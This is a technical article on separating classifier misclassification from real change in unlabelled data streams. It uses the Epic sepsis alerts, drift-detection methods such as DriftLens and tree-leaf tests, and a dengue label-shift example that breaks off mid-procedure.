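# Telling classifier errors from real change in a data stream without true labels

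## Why classifier errors and a changed data stream look alike without labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "sepsis likely" or "sepsis unlikely" for a patient, or "will default" or "will repay" for a loan. Developers train it on past items whose true classes are known, measure how often it errs, and then use it on new items. Their true classes arrive late, only for a few, or never, so the operator has to judge from the inputs and outputs whether the classifier works as well as it did in testing. An unusual run of outputs may come from the classifier's mistakes, a change in the items, or both, and the outputs can look the same in each case.

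Hospitals faced this problem in the spring of 2020. Many in the United States used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program from the medical-records company Epic Systems that scores each patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) counted its alerts, at most one per patient per day, before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients a day and the model alerted on 953 of them (9%). Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients a day and the model alerted on 1,363 (21%). The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April after nurses reported getting too many.

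Wong and colleagues offer one explanation for the higher share: hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would ever have set off an alert, the drop in patients alone would raise the share to 14% (953 alerts over 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day would then have to come from patients whose readings differed from those of the earlier weeks. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their study cannot show whether these patients had sepsis.

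A letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), gives an account of the same event that is less favourable to the model. It calls the Michigan alerts spurious, attributes them to changes in the patients' demographic characteristics, and adds that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of the writers knew the case first-hand as chair of the hospital committee that switched the model off, but the letter doesn't report how many alerts were true and how many were false. Those counts, from before and after March 2020, would have decided between the two accounts, which the total number of alerts could not do.

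### What can change in a stream

X is an item's input (such as a patient's temperature, laboratory values and age) and Y is its true class. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a data stream as data whose elements carry time stamps. It describes the stream at any moment by the joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives how often each combination of input and true class occurs. A stream is stationary while this distribution stays the same, and any change in it is non-stationarity.

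The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

In the product P(Y) × P(X|Y), P(Y) is the prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to each class, and P(X|Y) is the class-conditional distribution, the distribution of inputs within each true class. In the product P(X) × P(Y|X), P(X) is the distribution of inputs across all items, regardless of class, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each class for an item with a given input.

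Researchers name these changes after the factor that changes. In label shift, the prevalence changes while the class-conditional distributions stay the same. For example, more patients have sepsis, but the distribution of readings among septic patients is the same as before. In covariate shift, the inputs change while P(Y|X) stays the same. A ward may have more older patients, but a patient with given readings has the same chance of sepsis as before. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, a fever that used to indicate a bacterial infection now often has a viral cause, so a patient with the same reading has a lower chance of bacterial sepsis. The Michigan letter describes this kind of change.

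Authors define "concept drift" differently, so it helps to check which meaning each one uses. Webb and colleagues use it for any change in P(X, Y), while others use it only for a change in P(Y|X). *One or Two Things We Know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, lists "real drift" as a name for a change in P(Y|X) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(X). These changes can also happen together. If sepsis becomes more prevalent while the class-conditional distributions stay the same, then by Bayes' rule the probability of sepsis also rises for most readings, so label shift normally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X).

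### One flagged rate, several explanations

Take a classifier that flags items as belonging to one class of interest, and call the items that truly belong to it cases. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-cases that it flags. Every flagged item is either a case or a non-case. Cases make up a share of the stream equal to the prevalence, and the classifier flags a fraction TPR of them; non-cases make up the rest, and it flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

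flagged rate = TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)

With a prevalence of 10%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the classifier flags 9% + 4.5% = 13.5% of items. Suppose that some weeks later it flags 17.75%. A prevalence of 15% with unchanged error rates would produce this figure (13.5% + 4.25%), but so would an unchanged prevalence and TPR with an FPR of about 9.7% (9% + 8.75%). Without labels, the operator observes only the share of items flagged, which gives one equation in three unknowns (prevalence, TPR and FPR).

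Covariate shift also fits the data. In the simplest version, the input is a single yes-or-no reading and the classifier flags every yes. In the earlier period, two thirds of flagged items were cases (9 of 13.5), as were about 1.2% of unflagged ones (1 of 86.5). Under covariate shift, these two probabilities stay the same while the share of yes readings rises to 17.75%, which gives a prevalence of 12.8%.

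| What happened | Prevalence | TPR | FPR | Flagged | Flagged items that are cases | All items misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% | 67% | 5.5% |
| Label shift | 15% | 90% | 5% | 17.75% | 76% | 5.75% |
| Covariate shift | 12.8% | 92.6% | 6.8% | 17.75% | 67% | 6.9% |
| Only the non-cases changed | 10% | 90% | 9.7% | 17.75% | 51% | 9.75% |

An operator who looked only at the flagged rate would see the same jump in all three later rows. But the classifier's flags have become more trustworthy in one row, while half the flags are wrong in another. Checking even a modest number of flagged items would reveal those errors.

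The last row of the table, like the label-shift row, reflects a change in the data if the classifier's code and parameters stay the same. Such a classifier is a fixed function of the input, so its false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a non-case, can change only if the distribution of non-case inputs changes. The cancelled operations of 2020 are a plausible example. They took relatively healthy patients out of the wards, so the remaining non-septic patients were sicker, and the false-positive rate could rise without one additional case of sepsis. The steady background of misclassification, 5.5% in the table's top row, does not reflect a change and continues for as long as the stream is stationary.

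Classifier errors and real change are harder to tell apart when the class is rare. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic model at four health systems. At Michigan, after exclusions, 4.1% of hospital encounters involved sepsis, and at the threshold that caught 60% of these, the model also flagged 17% of the others. The equation gives a flagged rate of 18.8%, of which 16.3 points are false alarms. If sepsis doubled to 8.2% and nothing else changed, the flagged rate would rise only to about 20.5%. An increase in the FPR from 17% to 18.8% would have the same effect, so the doubling would be hard to tell from a slight rise in false positives.

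### Testing whether two samples differ

Operators usually check whether the outputs changed before asking why. The standard tool for this is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The operator compares a reference set from a period they trust with a recent stretch of the stream.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of items using a single number per item, such as a risk score. For every possible value, it computes the share of each set at or below that value, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. For example, if 60% of the reference patients and 45% of this week's patients scored 3 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other score, the statistic is 0.15. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets come from the same distribution. People often misread it as the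 probability that nothing has changed. With 200 independent scores in each set, the p-value in this example is about 0.02, and with 100 in each it is about 0.21. Many people raise an alarm when the p-value is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, which gives a false alarm in one test out of twenty when nothing has changed.

A large sample can also make a small difference statistically significant. With 5,000 scores in each set, a gap of 0.03 also yields a p-value of about 0.02, though few people would care about a gap that small. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites a deployment of supply-chain models in which Eck and colleagues found every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test highly significant but none operationally meaningful. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), Sethi and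 Kantardzic complain more generally that detectors working on unlabelled inputs react to any change in them, whether or not it affects the classification, and that staff then have to label data to find out that the change did not matter.

Monitoring also means testing repeatedly, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, twenty independent tests at the 0.05 level produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeated tests on one growing data set share data, so the false-alarm rate rises more slowly, but the increase is still large. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated 20,000 trials of a treatment with no effect. An analyst who tested once, at the end, found an effect in 5.1% of trials, while one who tested 100 times along the way and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 found an effect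 in 37.6%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that with most ordinary tests, an analyst who keeps testing will eventually reject a true hypothesis. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, found false-alarm rates more than twice the nominal level at 10,000 observations.

Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem. The observer can check them after every new item, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed level. Many of them use an e-process, a running score whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the observer stops, provided nothing has changed. Under that condition, Ville's inequality implies that a common type of e-process has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. In the simulation just described, the e-processes gave false alarms in about 2% of runs, but they were slower to detect real effects. With a real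 effect of 0.2 standard deviations, one of them detected it in 21% of runs by 200 subjects per group, compared with 52% for a single test planned for that sample size.

### Alarms with no change in the world

A test that guarantees a limit on false alarms can still exceed it in a stationary stream if the test's assumptions fail, and streams tend to violate the assumption that items are independent. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on artificial data streams, reports serial correlation (successive items resemble each other) in real-world data sets. The sepsis model's scores are likely to be correlated too, since it rescores each patient every 15 minutes. The median encounter at Michigan collected 93 scores, which are not equivalent to scores from 93 separate patients. If neighbouring items correlate at 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, the average of 300 items is only as precise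 as the average of 100 independent ones, and a test that treats all 300 as independent will find differences that are only noise.

In *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023), Hinder and colleagues ran a standard change-point detector on dependent streams that each contained a jump. They generated some streams from a stationary process and others from a non-stationary one, and the detector located the jump to within two items in both kinds. A single stretch of dependent data can wander or jump even when the process generating it is stationary. When the researchers gave the detector a suitable subsample of the data, it raised alarms only for the non-stationary process. The streams were artificial and designed to demonstrate the problem, so they don't show how often stationary processes produce such jumps in practice.

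The reference set also causes problems. Training data are a convenient reference, but they often reach the classifier by a different route than live data. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this on a University of Michigan model that predicts a hospital-acquired gut infection. They ran the model on 26,864 encounters from July 2020 to June 2021 with data from the live feed, and later ran it on the same encounters with data from the research warehouse, the source of the training set. Of the 8,070 input features, 77% differed between the two versions at least once, and 20% differed in more than 1% of instances.

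With the pipeline held fixed, only 116 features (1.4%) differed significantly between that year's patients and the previous year's. This count and the earlier one were measured differently, so their ratio does not show the relative size of the two effects. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case above a random non-case, gives a better comparison. It was 0.778 for the previous year, 0.783 on that year's warehouse data, and 0.767 on the live data. The drop on the live data was small and not statistically significant, but it came from the pipeline rather than the patients.

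Comparing flagged items with a reference set of confirmed cases is misleading for a different reason. In the worked example above, one third of the flagged items are non-cases even in the stationary period. Given enough items, the test will therefore reject the hypothesis of no change on the first day, before the stream has changed.

The apparent size of a real change also depends partly on the choice of recent window. In *The Window Dilemma* (2026), Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl describe a stream whose average climbs steadily from 0 to 10. If the operator splits it in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 5. Other splits approximate one end of the climb well and the other badly. The paper also points out that verifying an alarm is often infeasible in practice, because nobody records when the process behind a real stream changed.

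An update to the classifier can also look like a change in the data stream. When hospitals moved from the first to the second version of the Epic model, their alerts changed overnight, but sepsis incidence stayed in line with historical rates at all four sites in the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, between 7% and 14% of the encounters flagged by the old version involved sepsis, depending on the site, compared with 13% to 26% for the new one. If sensitivity and prevalence stay the same, doubling that share halves the number of flags, so to anyone monitoring only the flagged rate, sepsis would appear to drop sharply. Such an update at least appears in a log. The Michigan letter warns of a less visible change, in which a routine update to the records system redefines a variable that the classifier uses.

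### Changes that raise no alarm

The converse failure is more serious because no better test can fix it. Webb and colleagues give the example of a factory that makes two products, *a* and *b*, in equal numbers, with 10% of each defective. The factory then improves product *a*, and its defect rate falls to 5%. The overall defect rate drops from 10% to 7.5%, but an inspector who sees only which product each item is still sees equal numbers of *a* and *b*, because P(X) has not changed. Webb and colleagues call this pure class drift; in the vocabulary above it is concept shift with unchanged inputs.

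Solozobov tested whether label-free monitors respond when outcomes change but inputs do not. The test used 1.37 million loans issued from 2008 to 2018 by the lending platform Lending Club, and a simple model trained on the 2008 loans to predict default. Four monitors compared each later year with 2008. They tracked the distribution of the input features, the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of its confidence, and the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how undecided they are). Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of a growing fraction of loans, from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards, without changing any inputs. The flips did not change the readings of any of the four monitors at all in any of the ten years.

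The monitors could not have reacted, because they depend only on the inputs and a fixed model's predictions, neither of which had changed. The run therefore confirms that no label leaked into the software, but it does not show how often such shifts occur. Two other results from the same study matter more in practice. When Solozobov added noise to the inputs, the monitors gave identical readings whether or not up to 20% of the outcomes were also flipped. An alarm would have been justified there, but its size would not have reflected the extra damage. Even without tampering, ordinary change in borrowers over a decade pushed all four monitors past their thresholds from 2012 on, which kept the combined alarm at its maximum.

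Concept shift often changes the inputs too, and a label-free monitor can detect that change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) accordingly aims to detect only changes that affect P(X). But detecting a change in the inputs doesn't show how the classifier's errors have changed. Garg and colleagues give a general argument for this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Even with unlimited labelled data from the old period and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one, an operator can work out the classifier's new accuracy only if those data determine the new P(Y|X).

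Accuracy is the probability, averaged over the new inputs, that the classifier's output matches the true class. Suppose two versions of the new P(Y|X) both fit everything the operator has seen but differ on inputs that do occur. With two classes, a classifier can output, at each input, the class that is more probable under the first version than under the second. This classifier is strictly more accurate under the first version, but the operator's data are the same under both. No method of estimating accuracy can therefore be right for every classifier and every kind of shift. In the table above, for example, a flagged rate of 17.75% is compatible with three different error rates. Garg and colleagues build a similar example, in which the same unlabelled data lead to different errors under label shift and under covariate shift.

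Every label-free method therefore assumes that something stayed the same, whether or not its designers say so. If the operator assumes label shift, the only unknown in the flagged-rate equation is the prevalence, and the operator can solve for it, as health researchers do with dengue cases. If the operator assumes covariate shift, the old P(Y|X) still applies to the new inputs wherever the old data covered them. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. For example, if the distribution of new scores is not a mixture of the old distributions for cases and non-cases, label shift alone cannot have produced it. But unlabelled data cannot confirm an assumption, because any distribution of inputs that fits label shift also fits some concept shift with quite different errors.

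## Comparing each predicted class with its training data: a two-class example

The most direct way to look beyond the flagged rate is to examine the flagged items. The operator sorts recent items by predicted class and uses a two-sample test to compare each group with the training items that truly belong to that class. If the patients marked "sepsis likely" this month do not resemble the septic patients in the training data, the test rejects, but this alone does not show that septic patients have changed.

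A test that compares each predicted class with its training data eventually rejects the null hypothesis even in a stationary stream, because some flagged items are not cases. A predicted-class group, meaning all the items the classifier assigned to a class, also lacks the true members of that class that the classifier assigned elsewhere.

### What a predicted-class group contains

Write Ŷ for the class the classifier outputs. The items with Ŷ = 1 are a mixture of correctly and wrongly assigned ones:

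P(X | Ŷ=1) = q × P(X | Y=1, Ŷ=1) + (1 − q) × P(X | Y=0, Ŷ=1)

Here q is the share of the group that truly belongs to class 1. It follows from the flagged-rate equation:

q = TPR × prevalence / [TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)]

A fixed classifier assigns label 1 to everything inside some region of the input space. The first part of the mixture is therefore the portion of class 1 inside that region, and the second is the portion of class 0 inside it, so neither equals the class-conditional distribution P(X | Y=1). The predicted group differs from class 1 by truncation (it lacks the class 1 items outside the region) and by contamination (it includes class 0 items). With more than two classes, every other class can contribute items to the group.

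The formula also shows that a change in the inputs of class 1 can move the group, as one would hope. A change in the inputs of class 0 can also move it through the second part and the FPR, and a change in prevalence can move it through q.

### Two normal distributions and a cut

Suppose each input is a single number. Class 0 follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and class 1 follows N(2,1). Half of the stream belongs to each class. The classifier assigns everything above 1 to class 1. No other rule has a lower error rate when the classes are equally common, yet this one still misclassifies 15.9% of the items in each class.

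In the predicted-class-1 group, 84.1% of the items truly belong to class 1. Their mean is 2.29 because the cut has removed the low values. The other 15.9% come from the upper tail of class 0 and have a mean of 1.53. The whole group has a mean of 2.17, compared with 2 for true class 1. It also has no values below 1, while 15.9% of true class 1 falls below 1.

This last difference determines the result of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The true class has 15.9% of its values at or below 1 and the group has none, so the gap between their cumulative distributions at 1 is 0.159. The gap shrinks steadily above 1, so 0.159 is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. When the operator tests *n* items against a very large training set, the 5% critical value is about 1.36/√*n*, which falls to 0.159 at about 73 items. With more items than that, the test always rejects, because no sample of the group can contain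 a value below 1. An unchanged stream needs only about 150 items to produce 73 that the classifier assigns to class 1.

An operator might try to fix this by removing misclassified class-1 items from the training side. This deals with the truncation, because both sides now stop at 1, but the class-0 items misclassified as class 1 remain in the new data. The distance drops to 0.073, and the statistic reaches its critical value at about 340 items, so the false alarm still occurs, only later. If the new items had true labels, the operator could compare class 1 with class 1 and avoid both distortions.

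### Building the reference from the classifier's own predictions

To fix this, the operator runs the same classifier on labelled or unlabelled data from the trusted period and groups the items by predicted class, so that the reference groups also include the classifier's mistakes. If the stream is stationary, the new group and the reference group are samples from the same mixture, and the test raises false alarms at its nominal rate.

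The reference has to come from held-out data, which the developers did not use to train the classifier. A flexible classifier can overfit its training data, unlike the cut at 1 in this example. In *A Robust Drift Detection Algorithm with High Accuracy*, Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari (2023) trained random forests on 13 data sets and found an accuracy of 0.99 or 1.00 on the training items of all 13. On held-out items, accuracy was 0.85 for both a census data set on income and one on forest cover. A reference built from predictions on the training items would contain almost no wrongly assigned items, so the stream would look contaminated from the first day. The reference also has to come from the version of the classifier now in use, since an update that moves the cut changes which items fall in each predicted class.

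The table applies both versions of the test to the group predicted as class 1. The distances are between the full distributions, so distances measured on samples would also include sampling noise.

| What happened | All items misclassified | Group mean | Distance from true class-1 items | Distance from held-out items assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.9% | 2.17 | 0.159: false alarm | 0: no alarm beyond the nominal rate |
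| Label shift: class 1 falls to 20% of the stream | 15.9% | 1.96 | 0.159: alarm | 0.126: alarm, though P(X given Y) is intact |
| Class 1 moves from N(2,1) to N(1.5,1) | 23.4% | 1.92 | 0.159: alarm | 0.134: alarm |
| Class 0 moves from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1) | 23.4% | 2.11 | 0.159: alarm | 0.030: alarm only after some 2,000 items |
| One item in ten changes its true class at random, inputs unchanged | 22.7% | 2.17 | 0.159: alarm | 0: no alarm |

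With the true class as reference, the distance is the same in all five rows. It equals the share of class 1 that lay below the cut in training, so it reflects the classifier and gives no information about change. With the held-out reference, ordinary misclassification no longer causes alarms, but the test cannot distinguish label shift from a change in class 1 itself. Both lower the group mean to just over 1.9, and the test rejects after a similar number of items (about 117 for label shift and 102 for the change in class 1). Under label shift, the overall error rate stays at 15.9%, although 43% of the items in the group are now misclassified. When class 1 itself changes, the overall error rate rises by almost half.

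Looking at both groups helps somewhat. Under the label shift, the mean of the predicted-class-0 group also moves down, from −0.17 to −0.25, because fewer class-1 items are misclassified into it. When class 1 moves towards the cut, more of its items end up in that group and the mean rises to −0.11. An operator who knew that only one thing had changed could use the direction to tell which. But the movements are small, and a simultaneous change in class 0 could produce or hide either of them. The change in class 0 in the fourth row is nearly invisible in the predicted-class-1 group but gives a distance of 0.134 in the predicted-class-0 group.

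### Calibrating on held-out windows

DriftLens, a published detector for text, image and audio classifiers, works per predicted class in this way. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, designed it to monitor embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents an item internally just before it chooses a class. The operator sorts the embeddings by predicted class, reduces them to (typically) 75 dimensions, and summarises each group by its mean and covariance. A second summary covers all items together. For each new window of the stream, DriftLens computes the Fréchet distance between old and new summaries:

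distance = ‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2√(Σ_b Σ_w))

The first term is the squared distance between the baseline mean μ_b and the window mean μ_w. The second compares the covariances Σ_b and Σ_w, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

DriftLens takes its baseline groups from the classifier's predictions on its training data. These would be too clean a reference on their own, but DriftLens takes its alarm thresholds from held-out data. It draws 10,000 random windows from the test set, measures how far each lies from the baseline, discards the largest 1% of these distances, and uses the largest remaining one as the threshold. The threshold therefore already includes the normal gap between training data and unseen data.

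Greco and colleagues tested this on 17 combinations of data set and classifier. In most of them the change was a class that the classifier had never seen, such as images of the sea for a landscape classifier. In others the classes stayed the same but their members changed. For example, one classifier learned occupations from biographies in which all the nurses were women and everyone else was a man, then received biographies of male nurses and female attorneys. Each detector's score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on unchanged windows and its average accuracy on windows in which 5% to 20% of the items had changed. DriftLens beat four standard two-sample tests in 15 of the 17 cases. It averaged 0.82 on the larger data sets, where the other tests scored between 0.55 and 0.57, and 0.92 on the smaller ones, where they scored between 0.40 and 0.69.

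The preprint *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (2024) shows where much of the difference arose. On a classifier that identifies gender from photographs of faces, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on 61% of unchanged windows of 500 items and on every unchanged window of 1,000. On a classifier that identifies gender from voice recordings, it raised an alarm on 90% of unchanged windows of 500. DriftLens raised none on the faces and 3% on the voices, although its rate on the voices reached 16% with windows of 2,000. The standard tests compared unseen items with training items at a fixed p-value of 0.05, while DriftLens estimated from held-out windows how large a distance to expect. Because the statistic and the calibration both differed, the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the advantage. The calibration also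 reduces sensitivity. On the faces, with windows of 500, DriftLens detected only 64% of the windows in which one item in five had changed.

The per-class distances illustrate the mixture formula. When Greco and colleagues fed sea images to the landscape classifier, the "glacier" and "mountain" groups shifted most, while "forest" hardly shifted. The glaciers had not changed. The classifier had no class for the sea and labelled many of the new images as glaciers, so the alarm reflected both a real change in the stream and misclassification. To make this visible, DriftLens clusters the items in a group and displays the images nearest each cluster's centre. In the drifted "glacier" group, one cluster showed glaciers and the other showed the sea.

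Greco and colleagues used purity to measure how cleanly these clusters separate changed from unchanged items. Purity is the share of items that belong to the majority kind in their cluster, and it ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. It cannot fall below the share of the more common kind in the whole group, so the lower values may be less impressive than they look.

Greco and colleagues did not test label shift. Each unchanged window contained the classes in equal numbers. They list this as a limitation and plan to test unbalanced data. In the two-class example above, the one-dimensional Fréchet distance for the predicted-class-1 group would be 0.044 under the label shift and 0.075 under the change in class 1. Both would exceed a threshold set from balanced windows if the new windows were large enough.

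### Testing inside the leaves of a decision tree

Another way to avoid truncation is to compare items only within a small region of the input space. A decision tree sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features until each reaches an end point, called a leaf. A leaf is pure if all its training items belong to one class. *Partially Supervised Classification for Early Concept Drift Detection* (Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari, 2022) uses such a tree in a detector called PSDD. PSDD keeps the pure leaves with more than 20 training items, sends the new unlabelled items through the tree, and tests in each of these leaves whether the new items have the same mean as the training items. It raises an alarm when the share of leaves where the test rejects equal means exceeds a threshold, set at 1% in the paper.

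The reference consists of training items with known labels, so this is the uncorrected version of the test, restricted to regions where the classifier made no errors in training. The reference and the new data both include only items inside the leaf, which removes the truncation. Contamination remains, and in the same study it was substantial for some data sets. An ordinary decision tree scored 0.99 on the training part of the forest-cover data and 0.77 on held-out items, so nearly a quarter of new items landed in a leaf of the wrong class before the data changed.

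Fuccellaro and colleagues say that PSDD tracks changes in P(X|Y) and can tell harmful changes from harmless ones. They tested it on eight data sets, which they first shuffled to remove any existing change. They then altered either the quarter of the features that mattered most to the classifier or the quarter that mattered least, by adding random noise or by shuffling the values among items. A change counted as "real drift" if the accuracy fell by more than the normal gap between training and held-out data, and as "virtual drift" otherwise. (This differs from the use of "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X), since here the criterion is the classifier's accuracy.)

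PSDD detected 44% of the harmful changes and raised an alarm on 29% of the harmless ones, although its designers conclude that it "won't trigger any false alarms". The five other detectors all showed a similar trade-off. The one with the fewest alarms on harmless changes, at 19%, found 34% of the harmful ones, and the one that found the most harmful changes, at 83%, also reacted to 79% of the harmless ones. PSDD missed 84% of the harmful changes that came from shuffling. Shuffling a feature keeps its overall average the same, which may be why a test of means missed most of these changes. When noise altered the important features and PSDD reacted, it needed between 164 and about 20,800 changed items, depending on the data set.

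Their next version, the Real-Drift Detector, replaces the test of means with Levene's test, which compares variances. It tests every feature in each leaf and counts the leaf as changed if the test rejects equal variances for at least 30% of the features. The alarm depends on a count of changed leaves that gives purer leaves more weight. The reference is again the training items in the leaf, but up to 20% of them may now belong to other classes, so the reference includes some of the contamination that will appear in the stream. Fuccellaro and colleagues explain the weights partly as protection against sudden class imbalance, which is a form of label shift. Testing variances may also help with label shift. In the two-class example, the variance of the predicted-class-1 group falls from 0.64 to 0.59 under the label shift, but to 0.47 when class 1 moves.

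On ten real data sets, the Real-Drift Detector found on average 73% of the changes caused by shuffling the most important features and 84% of those caused by adding noise to them. It raised an alarm on 3% of the harmless shuffles and 8% of the harmless noise. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test caught all the harmful changes but also reacted to every instance of harmless noise. The Real-Drift Detector did much better than PSDD, though it missed every change in the forest-cover data.

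However, the study's summary score favors detectors that rarely raise alarms. The Real-Drift Detector had the highest score on seven of the ten real data sets and tied for the highest on two of the three artificial ones. On those two artificial sets, it scored 0.86 without raising an alarm in any run, even for harmful changes. A detector that never raises an alarm would also score 0.67 on most of the real data sets, because it would be right about every harmless change. Neither study of tree leaves included a change in prevalence or reported how often the detector raises an alarm on a stream with no change, so neither measures the two confusions in the table above.

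*Image Drift* (Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari, 2024), from the same group, assumes that each feature is a mixture of two normal distributions, one per class, as in the example above. Its Gaussian Split Detector estimates the means, spreads and proportions of the two distributions from the new, unlabelled items alone, finds the best cut between them, and raises an alarm if that cut is too far from the old one.

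If the assumption holds, this fit separates what the predicted-class groups mix together. With class 1 at 20%, it would return means still at 0 and 2 and a changed proportion. The detector then reduces the fit to the position of the cut, which would move from 1 to 1.69, so it would still raise an alarm under label shift. That alarm would have some use, since moving the cut would reduce the errors from 15.9% to 11.2% of items. On images, where the assumption is much less secure, the detector caught 80% of the harmful changes in clothing pictures but only 10% or 40% of those in handwritten digits, depending on how the researchers compressed the images.

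### Monitoring confidence instead of inputs

All these tests use the inputs or a network's representation of them. Monitoring the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it chose, takes less computation because confidence is one number per item for any kind of data. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance Over Time* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) pooled this number over all predicted classes and applied a change-point test. After each new item, the test compares the earlier and later parts of the stream so far at every possible split, and raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold that rises over time to limit false alarms.

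The reference is therefore the earlier part of the stream. Like held-out predictions, it already contains the classifier's usual errors, so a steady rate of misclassification raises no alarm. This approach requires no held-out data, but the stream must be stable at the start.

Ackerman and colleagues trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits with one digit left out, then introduced that digit into the stream after 1,000 items. They repeated this 50 times for each of eight digits and several patterns of change. False alarms stayed near the intended 5% with a test that reacts to any difference in distribution, but were about 10% with one that compares only means. Both tests rarely missed the new digit, though they performed worse when it made up a quarter of the stream or appeared only for a while. Repeated ordinary t-tests had false-alarm rates far above 5%. The researchers also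 selected up to ten of the most unusual items after each alarm, and in many scenarios an average of 60% or more of these were the new digit. Some of them stood out because the classifier was unusually confident about them, although it had no correct label to give them.

The confidence signal misses different changes from those the predicted-class groups miss. In the two-class example, confidence depends only on an item's distance from the cut, which has the same distribution in both classes. The pooled confidence therefore does not change if class 1 falls from 50% to 20% of the stream. This suits an operator who wants to ignore label shift, but not one who needs to know that 43% of the items assigned to class 1 are now wrong. In a less symmetrical example, label shift would usually change the confidence somewhat.

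*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of classifiers built on language models, found the same problem in practice. Detectors based on confidence or embeddings detected label shift in only 0% to 1% of the test streams, because each input still resembled earlier ones and the model was as confident as before. A chi-squared test on the predicted classes, which compares how often the classifier outputs each class with how often it did before, detected 95% of these streams with a smaller model and 99% with a larger one. Its false-alarm rates on streams with no change were 6% and 10%, above the 5% target.

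*Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Raz and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the IBM researchers, therefore uses the predicted classes along with the confidence. But counting the predicted classes gives the flagged rate again, which depends on the three unknowns. The two-class classifier would assign 29.5% of items to class 1 after the label shift and 42.5% after class 1 moved towards the cut. A prevalence of 39% with no change within either class would also give 42.5%.

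## Dengue cases: when only the class proportions change

Label shift leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged, so a fixed classifier keeps its TPR and FPR. Any lasting change in the flagged rate must then come from a change in prevalence. Disease outbreaks are the usual example. An outbreak of dengue, a viral fever spread by mosquitoes, brings more dengue patients to the clinic, but their symptoms should be much the same as those of earlier dengue patients.

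In *Sequential label shift detection in classification data*, Evans and G'Sell (2024) built an outbreak detector on this assumption. They used the records of 5,720 feverish patients aged 15 or under from three Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue according to a gold-standard test. They used 1,000 of these patients to train a classifier on eight readings, including temperature, white blood cell count and platelet count. Its AUROC was about 0.8. The detector uses the classifier's score for each new patient, without the true diagnosis.

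### From eight readings to one score

Detecting a change in eight readings at once is hard without assumptions, because the readings can change in many ways. Under label shift, only the proportion of patients with dengue changes, and the distribution of readings within each group, dengue and not dengue, stays the same.

The standard tool for detecting a change in a sequence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a patient's readings after the change divided by their probability before it. By Bayes' rule, it depends on the readings only through the old probability of dengue given those readings, which is what the classifier's score *s* estimates:

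ratio = (new prevalence / old prevalence) × s + [(1 − new prevalence) / (1 − old prevalence)] × (1 − s)

Evans and G'Sell simulated a rise in prevalence from 30% to 68%, which corresponds to a fivefold increase in dengue in the population. For a patient with score s, the ratio is then 2.27s + 0.46(1 − s). A score of 0.8 gives a ratio of 1.90, which counts as evidence for an outbreak, while a score of 0.1 gives 0.64, which counts against it. A score of 0.30, the old prevalence, gives exactly 1.

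The detector combines these ratios with a procedure called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). It starts at 1 and, for each patient, does the following:

new total = max(1, old total) × ratio

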